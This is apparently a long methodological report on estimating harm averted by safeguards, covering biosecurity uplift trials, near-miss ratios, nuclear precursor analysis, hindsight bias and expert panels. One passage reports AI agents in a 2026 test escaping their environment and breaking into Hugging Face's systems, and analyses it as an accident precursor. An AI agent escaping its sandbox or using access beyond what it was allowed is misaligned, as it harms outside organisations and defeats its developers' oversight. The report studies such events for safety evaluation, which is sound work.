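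The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rate they observed without models, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

A safeguard can't remove help that the model doesn't give, so the trial's results limit how much harm safeguards could have averted. If people like the participants had been attackers, even perfect safeguards on the mid-2025 models would probably have prevented at most about 7 laboratory successes per 100 attempts, and possibly none. Righetti's high-risk scenario assumes that AI raises graduates' success rate by 10 percentage points over three months. The trial suggests that the models gave less help than that, although it ran for only eight weeks and simplified some of the tasks.

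The limit doesn't apply to experts, or to novices who spend a year learning to use the models well. Participants also received their equipment and materials and didn't have to avoid the police, so the trial tested only part of what an attack would require.

The limit would be much higher if it were estimated from tests on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. If success in the laboratory increased by the same factor, perfect safeguards would prevent 76 percent of successes among novices who use the models, but the laboratory trial does not support a figure that high.

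The laboratory trial's result applies only to models from mid-2025. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. METR proposes repeating such trials about every six months and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) seems to strengthen the case for repeating them. It reanalyzes the participants' transcripts and finds that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Safeguards on current models may therefore avert more harm than the trial would suggest, but measuring how much more requires another laboratory trial.

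### Data, judgment and ways to be wrong

Trials and safeguard tests provide direct data on how much help a model gives and how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Natural epidemics provide indirect evidence for the number of deaths. To estimate persistence, Righetti used past terrorist plots and a survey, then checked the result against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

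The estimate of the number of attackers rests mostly on judgment, and it affects the result more than any other input in the example. Public records miss plots that police stopped quietly or that people abandoned. Publicly known US cases involving the poison ricin average about one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions is more than ten a year. Better methods for eliciting judgments can narrow this disagreement but can't supply the missing records.

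Experts can be badly wrong about the measurable links too. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with models would succeed, about five times the actual rate. The respondents also thought laboratory help was only part of the risk. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent if a later trial found success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to only about double the risk.

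Some disputes could raise or lower the estimate. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak barrier to misuse. If this is right, novices may already succeed more often than modeled, which leaves less harm for a safeguard to avert. Alternatively, novices may mainly lack good advice, which leaves more harm for a safeguard to avert.

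Models of cyberattacks have the same structure but can be checked against more data, because attacks are frequent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. An evaluator could compare its predictions with later losses, though even present losses are uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the harm that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add, tries baseline losses of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion. Because it sets the number of additional attacks as a fraction of existing ones, most of that tenfold range should carry through to its estimate of the added harm.

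Evaluators can test individual links in an estimate of the harm averted from biological attacks, though they can't check the total against outcomes as they can with an epidemic simulation. A trial like Hong and colleagues' could include a third group that uses the AI models with safeguards on. If that group did as well as the group using them without safeguards, the safeguards would avert little harm from people like the participants, even if the company's testers had taken a long time to evade them. By Lehr's rule, detecting a fall in success from 20 to 10 percent would take about 200 people per group, or 600 in all. The safeguards would also have to respond to the trial's harmless practice tasks as they would to dangerous ones.

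In the worked example, the chance of an epidemic within five years is only 2 percent with the safeguards on, so an attack that caused one in that time would be strong evidence that the model had underestimated the risk. Investigators would still have to find out whether the attacker had used the assistant before they could blame the safeguards.

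## Near misses and accident precursors

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a dropped hammer that lands beside a worker. Near misses are appealing as evidence when accidents are rare. A factory that averages one death every twenty years will probably have none in the five years after it installs new safety equipment, whether or not the equipment works. Over the same five years it might record hundreds of near misses, which would be plenty of data if an evaluator could use them to estimate the expected number of accidents.

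The best-known conversion rate comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance and concluded in the 1930s that 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury occur for each major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, estimated 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. Either set of numbers can be drawn as a layered triangle, which many companies still use to set their safety priorities.

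People use the accident triangle to support three claims: that minor events outnumber serious ones, that the ratio between them is constant, and that reducing minor events reduces serious ones in proportion. An evaluator who wants to count prevented accidents has to rely on the third claim, which has the weakest support.

### Testing the triangle

Minor events usually outnumber serious ones. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* found this pattern in records from large multinational companies. Official counts can look different. From 2000 to 2012, US mines reported 99,643 injuries that caused lost working time and 22,140 near misses, because the law requires them to report only certain kinds of near miss, such as unplanned roof falls and fires.

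The ratio varied from company to company in the ASSP study, and the study also cites a change in the United States as a whole. Over 15 years, the rate of recorded nonfatal injuries fell by 51 percent while the death rate fell by only 25.5 percent, so the number of injuries per death fell by about a third. Nobody can check Heinrich's own figures, because the original data are no longer available.

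In 2011, the safety consultant Fred Manuele disputed the claim about proportional cuts, arguing that deaths and severe injuries often occur without any minor events as warning. One of Heinrich's defenders, quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, replies that the numbers were only a theory, never meant as statistical data. That may be a fair defense of Heinrich, but it is also a good reason not to use the numbers in calculations.

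### Do minor accidents at a mine predict deaths?

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, tested whether minor events at a mine predict a death there in the following year. The two researchers, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, used 13 years of records from 27,446 mines. There were 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year. Their logistic regressions estimate how much each additional event multiplies the odds of a fatal year:

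| Event in the previous year | By itself | Adjusted for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury without lost days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent effect comes from the size of the mine, since a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind. In the adjusted model, a tenfold increase in hours worked multiplies the odds of a fatal year by about six. Near misses still predict deaths after the adjustment, but each one raises the odds by only 2 percent (95 percent interval, 1 to 3 percent).

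Yorio and Moore found the triangle's order, in which more severe events predict deaths more strongly, when they grouped mines by the total number of days that injured workers lost, but not in these categories. After adjustment for hours worked, mines with more than 100 lost days had 2.69 times the odds of a death compared with mines with none. But they chose the boundaries between groups after trying several in the same data, which probably makes the pattern look clearer than it is.

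They also calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08. Odds ratios multiply, so the right calculation is

$$\frac{\ln 6.63}{\ln 1.08} \approx 25,$$

and the adjusted figures give about 16. An evaluator could therefore take three different exchange rates from the same mines.

Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, present these results to the mining industry as support for the triangle. The paper uses the same data and models, so it is not independent confirmation. It does add a breakdown of causes, which counts against proportional cuts:

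| Cause | Share of near misses | Share of injuries with lost or restricted days | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof falls | 73% | 3% | 9% |
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 0.4% | 10% | 29% |
| Handling materials | 0.2% or less | 34% | 1.3% or less |

If mines ended roof falls, reported near misses would fall by 73 percent and deaths by 9 percent. Ending haulage accidents would cut deaths by 29 percent but barely reduce near misses. A former safety director at General Motors told Safety+Health that the company had a similar mismatch in the late 1980s. The hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains, but senior managers believed that driving minor injuries almost to zero would eliminate deaths.

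The mine data support using minor events to choose which mines to inspect first. A company with fifty mines could reasonably start with the ones that have the most lost days. Yorio and Moore go further and expect that reducing minor events will reduce deaths by some unknown proportion. This is plausible where minor events and deaths share a cause, but their regressions don't test it. They show only that mines with more minor events are more dangerous, and a mine could cut its minor events without becoming safer.

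### Why a fixed ratio does not count prevented accidents

Suppose a factory records 600 near misses in one year and 300 in the next, after a safety campaign. The drop of 300 would correspond to one major injury averted under Heinrich's ratio.

The harm averted depends on which near misses disappeared. Reviewers in the ASSP study judged that 21 percent of reported cases could realistically have killed or seriously injured someone. At that rate, 126 of the factory's 600 near misses were dangerous. If the 300 near misses that the campaign eliminated all came from the other 474, it averted no serious injuries. If they included all 126 dangerous ones, it may have averted every serious injury the factory would have had.

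The factory could improve on the ratio by counting only the dangerous near misses. It would need to judge its own cases, because the share of minor injuries with serious potential ranged from 10 to 36 percent among the companies in the study. The study also found that dangerous and harmless cases had different causes, but this difference is partly a result of how the cases were rated. Reviewers judged how dangerous a case was from the same written account that described its cause, so a case involving a suspended load would tend to count as dangerous because of the load.

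A safeguard that works at the last moment can increase the number of near misses. If builders hang a net under a bridge, workers who would have died in a fall survive, and their falls count as near misses. Anyone who estimated deaths by multiplying near misses by a fixed ratio would wrongly conclude that the net had increased deaths.

### How the nuclear industry weighs near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a better method, which gives each event its own probability of becoming an accident. It set up the Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. The program defines an accident as severe damage to a reactor's core, and a precursor as an event that completes part of a known sequence leading to such damage.

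The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines the conditional core-damage probability as the probability that an event would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. Analysts start from a model of the particular plant. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains that they set the equipment that failed during the event as failed in the model, allowing for the chance that operators could have recovered it, and assign everything else its usual chance of failing.

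Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A plant loses its outside power supply. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 2 percent of the time, and if both fail, there is a 5 percent chance that operators won't restore power before the core overheats. If the failures are independent, the probability is

$$0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.00002,$$

or 20 in a million. Now suppose that one generator was already out for repair. Its chance of failing is 1 instead of 0.02, so the probability rises to 1,000 in a million. A simple count would treat these two events as equal, although one is fifty times as dangerous as the other. At the Catawba plant in 1996, outside power failed while a backup generator was unavailable for maintenance, and the NRC put the probability at about 2,000 in a million.

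Broken equipment can be a precursor even if nothing else goes wrong. Analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time it lasted, up to a year. An event of either kind generally counts as a precursor at a probability of one in a million and as a "significant" precursor at one in a thousand. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that only 262 of the 63,005 events and conditions evaluated between 1969 and 2005 exceeded the one-in-a-million threshold.

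### Adding the probabilities

NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* gives separate probabilities for six events in fiscal year 2014:

| Reactor | Event | Chance of core damage, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim | Loss of outside power | 30 |
| Millstone 3 | Loss of outside power | 20 |
| Millstone 2 | Loss of outside power | 10 |
| Shearon Harris | Shutdown after signs of a fire | 6 |
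| Calvert Cliffs 2 | Shutdown after water got in during bad weather | 5 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 2 | Transformer fire and explosion | 2 |
| Total | | 73 |

The total, 0.000073, is the expected number of core-damage accidents from these six events. If the same six events kept recurring, with everything else failing at its usual rate, core damage would occur about once in every 14,000 repetitions of the set. The total is valid even though the two Millstone reactors lost power at the same time, because expected numbers can be added even when events are related.

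Ten other precursors that year were equipment faults, which the NRC placed in broad bands of risk. The lower limits of those bands add up to 37 in a million and the upper limits to 370 in a million, so the six exact figures could be a small part of the year's total.

Faults that exist in a reactor at the same time should be analyzed together. In 2002, inspectors found that the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had corroded. If it had burst, the plant would have needed emergency cooling equipment that was also faulty. Separate analyses of three failings by the plant's operator gave risks of core damage of 400, 30 and 3 in a million, a total of 433. When the NRC analyzed the faults together, it estimated the risk at 6,000 in a million.

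The figures also change as investigators learn more. On the day of a power failure at the Byron plant in 2012, the NRC's first estimate was 7 in a million. After inspectors found a design flaw in the plant's protection against low voltage, the estimate rose to 100 in a million.

The number of precursors is a poor guide to the total risk because a few events contribute most of it. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them account for about 65 percent of the summed risk, so preventing those two would have reduced the risk more than preventing the other 72.

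### Which safeguard gets the credit?

The sum measures the risk that remained with every safeguard in place. To find how much risk one safeguard averted, the evaluator has to run the model again without that safeguard.

In the invented example, a plant with only one generator would have had a probability of 1,000 in a million instead of 20, so the second generator averted 980. If operators could never restore power in time, the probability would have been 400, so their skill averted 380. These credits can't be added together. With one generator and no chance of restoring power, the probability would have been 20,000, so the two safeguards together averted 19,980, far more than the 1,360 obtained by adding their separate credits. The evaluator has to state which other safeguards remain in the alternative world, as with several warnings about the same danger.

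The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) cited a falling rate of precursors as evidence that the agency's oversight was effective. The report on 2024 found no significant trend over ten years and drew the same conclusion. A flat rate is some reassurance that safety has not become much worse, but neither report estimates what the rate would have been with weaker oversight.

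### More reports from safer airlines

Nuclear plants must report certain events by law, so their yearly totals are somewhat comparable. Totals from voluntary systems are much harder to interpret. In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Reports grew from a few thousand a year in the late 1970s to roughly 100,000 by the late 2010s, while fatal airline accidents in the United States became much rarer.

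Growth in air traffic explains some of the increase in reports, but people also have to know about the reporting system and trust it. An airline that earns its pilots' trust can learn about hazards sooner and fix them, so its reports may rise as it becomes safer. An airline that started punishing pilots for mistakes could receive fewer reports while becoming more dangerous.

Voluntary reports are best for finding out what can go wrong and why, while flight recorder data are better for estimating how often it goes wrong.

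### A precursor record for AI

Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for near misses, voluntary or compulsory. The incident laws in the EU, California and New York leave out nearly all events that hurt nobody. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a reporting system for adverse events, mainly to understand harms that arise once people are using AI models. An AI agent that gets partway out of a test environment before its developer stops it would usually fall outside such rules, although a nuclear regulator would want to know about the equivalent event.

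The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be a useful first entry in a precursor record. It was already a harm to Hugging Face, but it was also a precursor to anything worse that agents might do on computers they are not supposed to reach. A possible sequence, in general terms, is:

| Step | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents in a test reach outside computers | Happened |
| They break into another organization's systems | Happened |
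| Nobody stops them in time | Did not happen, because Hugging Face stopped them |
| They cause serious damage | Did not happen |

Heinrich's ratio would imply about two major accidents if each of the roughly 700 agents counted as a near miss, but only a three-hundredth of one if the whole break-in counted as a single near miss. A precursor analysis doesn't depend on this choice because it estimates how likely the remaining steps were.

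Nobody can calculate that likelihood well yet. Suppose the chance that a target fails to stop such agents in time is between 10 and 80 percent, and the chance that they then do serious damage is between 0.1 and 20 percent. The probability of serious damage would be between 0.01 and 16 percent. Nuclear engineers can estimate the likelihood of an accident better because they have a model of each plant and decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail.

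A shared record could start to supply such data for AI. For each event, it would list which barriers failed, which one held, who noticed and how long that took. The July entry would show that the victim stopped the attack days before the developer traced it to its own test. If later entries showed the same pattern, that would justify assigning developers' own monitoring a high chance of failure in the model. The record would need reports from people as well as automatic logs, since a study cited by Sidhu and colleagues found that people reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI cloud services that monitors had not reported. It would also need the total number of test runs, as a measure of exposure.

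AI developers, unlike nuclear engineers, can also repeat the event. OpenAI could run the same agents through the same test many times in a sealed copy of the network, with a new safeguard switched on in a random half of the runs. If agents got out in 40 of 200 runs without the safeguard and 10 of 200 with it, the safeguard would have prevented about three quarters of the escapes. That figure would hold only for those agents in that test, and only if they behaved in the sealed copy as they had on the real network.

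## Asking experts what would have happened

An evaluator has to ask experts what would have happened when a response leaves nothing to compare or simulate. Some responses cover everyone at once, and the harm has no useful history, no credible model of how it arises, and too few precursors to learn from. The 2024 election safeguards come close to this, as does the question of whether a legislature would have passed a law without a warning. Even a formal model can depend on judgment for its most important inputs, as the uplift model does for the number of attackers.

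Experts' estimates of what would have happened can't be checked the way forecasts usually are. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and then loses. The general may have judged badly or just been unlucky. The standard solution is to collect many battles that generals gave a 70 percent chance and see whether they won about 70 percent of them. Pooling doesn't help with counterfactuals, because none of them has a known outcome. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, points out that nobody can refute a person who says the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7 percent, or 98.6 percent. Since no such war happened, we can rule out only 100 percent.

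### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff's paper, a reprint from 1975, is the founding study of hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible endings. One group learned nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one. With 20 students in each group, the average probabilities for the war were:

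| Ending | Group told no ending | Group told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students gave an ending a higher probability when they were told it had happened. This held in all 24 comparisons, across four events and several groups of students, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then told 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their probabilities for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed the answers of people who didn't know the ending, and they were off by 8.7 points. Telling an expert to ignore what happened is therefore unlikely to help much.

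In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an event had ended a certain way roughly doubled the odds they gave that ending. Suppose experts would have put the chance of an attack without some safeguard at 30 percent, and no attack comes. If knowing this doubles the odds they give to no attack, the 30 percent falls to about 18, and the estimated benefit of a safeguard that removed the whole risk falls by two fifths. This is only a rough extension of the result, since Fischhoff didn't ask what would happen with and without a response. Experts could also explain the absence of an attack by deciding that the safeguard was bound to work, which would inflate the estimate of averted harm.

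Some revision after the event is justified. If the company's logs show that hardly anyone tried to misuse the product, experts should lower their estimate of the harm that would have occurred without the safeguard. Experts show hindsight bias when they revise further than the evidence supports, usually without noticing.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, but its pooled effect of 0.12, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.37, suggests a small bias. The other failure may be the same study, because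 both examined depressive symptoms and report their results in almost the same words. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average effect of about 0.4. The bias is probably real, but Fischhoff's experiments are a poor guide to how large it will be on any particular panel.

The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that this reduced the bias in judgments about scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication of the bias itself in that setting. Hal Arkes and colleagues found in 1988 that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias about a diagnosis after writing down a reason for each possible diagnosis. One or two alternatives are enough. People who struggle to think of ten may take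 the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was inevitable.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias, in which a decision's result affects people's opinion of the decision, can occur even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no showed the bias too.

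Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case in a preregistered study of 692 people. The outcome changed ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. One likely reason is that the original students each saw both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, whereas each person in the new study saw only one. An evaluator can ask a panel to rate the same decision with a good and a bad ending. Telling the panel about the effect may also help, since making evaluators aware of it seemed to counteract it in research on auditor negligence.

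A panel will misjudge how much harm a safeguard averted if it judges the safeguard's quality by its result. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 20 percent to 5 percent, and the accident happens anyway. The safeguard still reduced that year's risk by 15 percentage points, but panelists who think worse of it after the accident will be tempted to give a lower figure.

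In another experiment, closer to the case of a warning, Baron and Hershey told people what a gambler would have won by choosing the other option. People rated the same choice about 5 points higher, on a scale from −30 to 30, when the rejected option would have paid less. After a successful response to a warning, nobody can see what would have happened if people had not acted, so approval depends on what people imagine.

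### Disasters that almost happened

A near miss can be evidence of danger, but people often take it as evidence of safety. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the calculated risk is the same. In one experiment, the researchers gave two groups the same failure data for a simulated Mars rover, but only one group also got a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to drive the rover through a storm.

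A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect and encouraged precautions. Schneier (2015) quotes the study's abstract in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

Evaluators should probably ask experts how close the disaster came, but the answers often depend on what the experts already believe. In the 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock surveyed historians and foreign-policy specialists about points where history might have gone another way. They tended to accept "almost happened" accounts that suited their theories and reject the others. Those who trusted nuclear deterrence, for example, doubted that the Cold War had come close to nuclear war. Tetlock found the same habit in experts whose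 forecasts had failed. Some who had expected the Soviet Union to survive said they were almost right because the hard-line coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.

An expert who campaigned for a safeguard is likely to find it easy to believe that disaster was near, and one who opposed it is likely to find that far-fetched, so a panel should include both. Before describing any near miss, the evaluator could also ask each expert what sort of event would count as one.

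### Running the panel

Suppose a company is launching a voice-cloning tool. After warnings about scam calls that imitate relatives, it includes a check that requires the speaker to read out a random sentence. The check applies to every customer from the first day, so there is no holdout group and no record from before the check. The company wants to know how many people the check saves from losing money in its first year.

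The evaluator first describes the alternative world in writing. In that world, the company launches the same tool on the same day without the check, while banks, police and rival tools behave as they otherwise would. The evaluator counts all victims, regardless of which tool the scammer used.

The next step is to split the question into parts that people can think about separately. One expert, A, might give these answers:

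| Part | A's estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Voices that scammers would clone with the tool in a year without the check | 20,000 | 5,000 to 60,000 |
| Share that the check blocks | 70% | From the company's tests |
| Share of blocked scammers who don't find another tool | 25% | 5% to 60% |
| Victims per cloned voice | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.3 |

Treating the estimates as independent averages, A expects the check to save

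$$20{,}000 \times 0.7 \times 0.25 \times 0.1 = 350 \text{ people.}$$

The company can test how often the check works, so the experts don't have to guess it. The tests can't show how many blocked scammers give up, and changing that number alone changes A's answer from 70 people to 840.

Splitting a question can also distort the answer. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found that experts judged a violent end to the Cuban missile crisis more likely overall after considering the possible violent endings one by one. Splitting an outcome into a long chain of necessary steps can make it seem less likely, because each added probability below 100% lowers the product. The evaluator should therefore ask for the overall probability separately and find out why it differs from the product.

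The experts then answer alone, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. Asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess helps, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The experts also answer some questions whose answers the evaluator knows but they don't.

Most panels base those questions on facts, such as the number of voice scams that police recorded last quarter, but a person can know such facts and still be bad at counterfactuals. Results from randomized holdouts make better questions because they are about counterfactuals. For example, the evaluator could describe Twitter's prompt about offensive replies and ask how much it reduced them (the answer is 6.4 percent), provided that nobody on the panel knows the study. The forecasters who overestimated novices' laboratory success about fivefold would have learned something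 useful from a few such questions.

The evaluator then shows the panel the answers without names. The experts discuss them to exchange reasons and clear up misunderstandings, but they don't have to agree. In this case, expert C first says 5,000 people, then learns in the discussion that the question was about victims, not calls. Everyone then answers again in private. A stays at 350, B says 500 and C says 2,000. The evaluator still has to combine the three answers.

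### Should better experts count for more?

The simplest way to combine them is to give every expert the same weight, which yields 950 people. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by their answers to the known questions. Each expert gives three numbers for every question, which they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5 percent of the true answers fall below the lowest number, 45 percent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 percent above the highest. The calibration score is

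$$C = P\left( \chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i} \right),$$

where N is the number of questions, p holds those four expected shares and s holds the shares that occurred. It is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. An information score rewards narrow ranges, and the weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

Suppose there are ten known questions. For A, the four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers. For B they contain 1, 3, 4 and 2, and for C they contain 2, 2, 3 and 3. The information scores are invented:

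| Expert | True answers inside the 90 percent range | Calibration | Information | Weight | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 60% | 350 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 37% | 500 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 3% | 2,000 |

C's ranges are narrow and often wrong, so C gets almost no weight, and the combined estimate falls from 950 to about 455. (Cooke's method can also exclude experts below a minimum calibration score, and it combines whole probability distributions, which gives a range as well as an average.)

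Ten questions are enough to show that C is poorly calibrated, but they hardly distinguish A from B, because even a perfectly calibrated expert would get 7 or fewer answers inside the range about 7 percent of the time.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. The true answers to a panel's main questions are rarely known, so they set the performance weights using 80 percent of the questions with known answers and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were still better calibrated. An earlier analysis by Robert Clemen had found no reliable advantage for performance weights, though Cooke objected to its method of leaving out questions one at a time.

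The evidence moderately favors performance weights for questions like those with known answers. It doesn't show whether they are better for counterfactuals, and when estimating averted harm, a range that is too narrow is usually a bigger problem than one that is too wide. It would be sensible to publish both figures, 455 and 950, so that readers can see that the answer depends on how much to trust C.

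### Estimates written down before the outcome

The best protection against hindsight is to collect the estimates before anyone knows what happened. The panel on voice cloning could have met before the launch and predicted the number of victims with and without the check. The biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when they gave separate probabilities of an epidemic with and without safeguards. If the launch has already happened, the evaluator can look for experts who haven't heard the result and give them only the information that was available before the launch.

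Only the prediction of how many victims there will be with the check can later be compared with the real number, and this is a weak test of an expert's estimate of the harm averted. Suppose two experts both predict 1,000 victims with the check, and 1,000 people lose money. If one predicted 1,350 victims without the check and the other predicted 5,000, both were right about the actual outcome, but they disagree about whether the check saved 350 people or 4,000.

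Early estimates also miss what experts could legitimately have learned during the year. For example, a free tool of the same quality might come out in July, and blocked scammers could switch to it. The panel can prepare for this by recording conditional estimates. A might say that with such a tool available, only 5 percent of blocked scammers would give up, instead of 25 percent. The July release would then lower A's figure for the year from 350 to 210, if the scams are spread evenly over the year, and nobody would have to make a new judgment in hindsight.

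Recording predictions early doesn't prevent exaggeration. People who issued the warning have a reason to make the predicted harm without the check high if they know the evaluator will use it to calculate credit. It is better to have them explain their reasoning to the panel than serve on it.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward effort on questions that will never have an answer. Each forecaster predicts what other forecasters will say and is scored on how close they come. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everybody expects the others to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one to give. In a test on questions that did have answers, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*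 (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) suggests using the method to judge how much different measures reduce a risk.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from questions with checkable answers, where forecasters could expect the others to know or find the relevant facts. A score based on agreement can't detect an error that everyone shares. If the whole field overestimates how many scammers would have used the tool, the forecasters who best predict that overestimate will get the highest scores.

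## Why AI safeguards are hard to evaluate, and which design to choose

Evaluators of AI safeguards have to rely on expert judgment more often than evaluators of vaccines or road laws, because AI breaks several of the other methods' assumptions at the same time. None of the obstacles is new, but most are worse for AI:

| Obstacle | Assumption it breaks | Vaccines and road safety | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
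| Everyone gets the safeguard at once | Some similar people go without it | Road laws often start everywhere on one day, but new vaccines are usually scarce at first | Worse than for vaccines, because a company can update every user in an afternoon |
| The model changes in the same release | Nothing else changed at that time | Rare, since a seat belt stays the same for years | Much worse |
| Capability and use grow quickly | The old trend would have continued | Traffic grows slowly, epidemics quickly | Worse than for roads |
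| The worst harms are rare or unseen | There is enough harm to count | Common, but past cases usually exist | Worse, because some of the harms have never happened |
| Misuse moves to other models | The response does not affect untreated units | Vaccines also protect unvaccinated people | Worse, because switching takes minutes |
| Developers choose safeguards in light of the risk | Units with and without the safeguard face similar risks | Places with more deaths often act first | About the same |
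| Companies hold the data | The evaluator can see harm and exposure | Governments record deaths and crashes | Much worse |

Suppose a company releases a new chatbot model together with a new safeguard, and harmful answers fall from 100 per million conversations to 60. The safeguard averted 90 if the new model would have given 150 without it, but none if the model would have given 60 anyway. The company can separate the two effects by randomizing the model and the safeguard independently, but the result may not stay valid for long. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by experimenters from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other organizations, gives the example of a two-week test of a coding agent on routine debugging. If people later use the agent to move whole programs to a new system, no amount of data from the test can show the agent's effect on that task.

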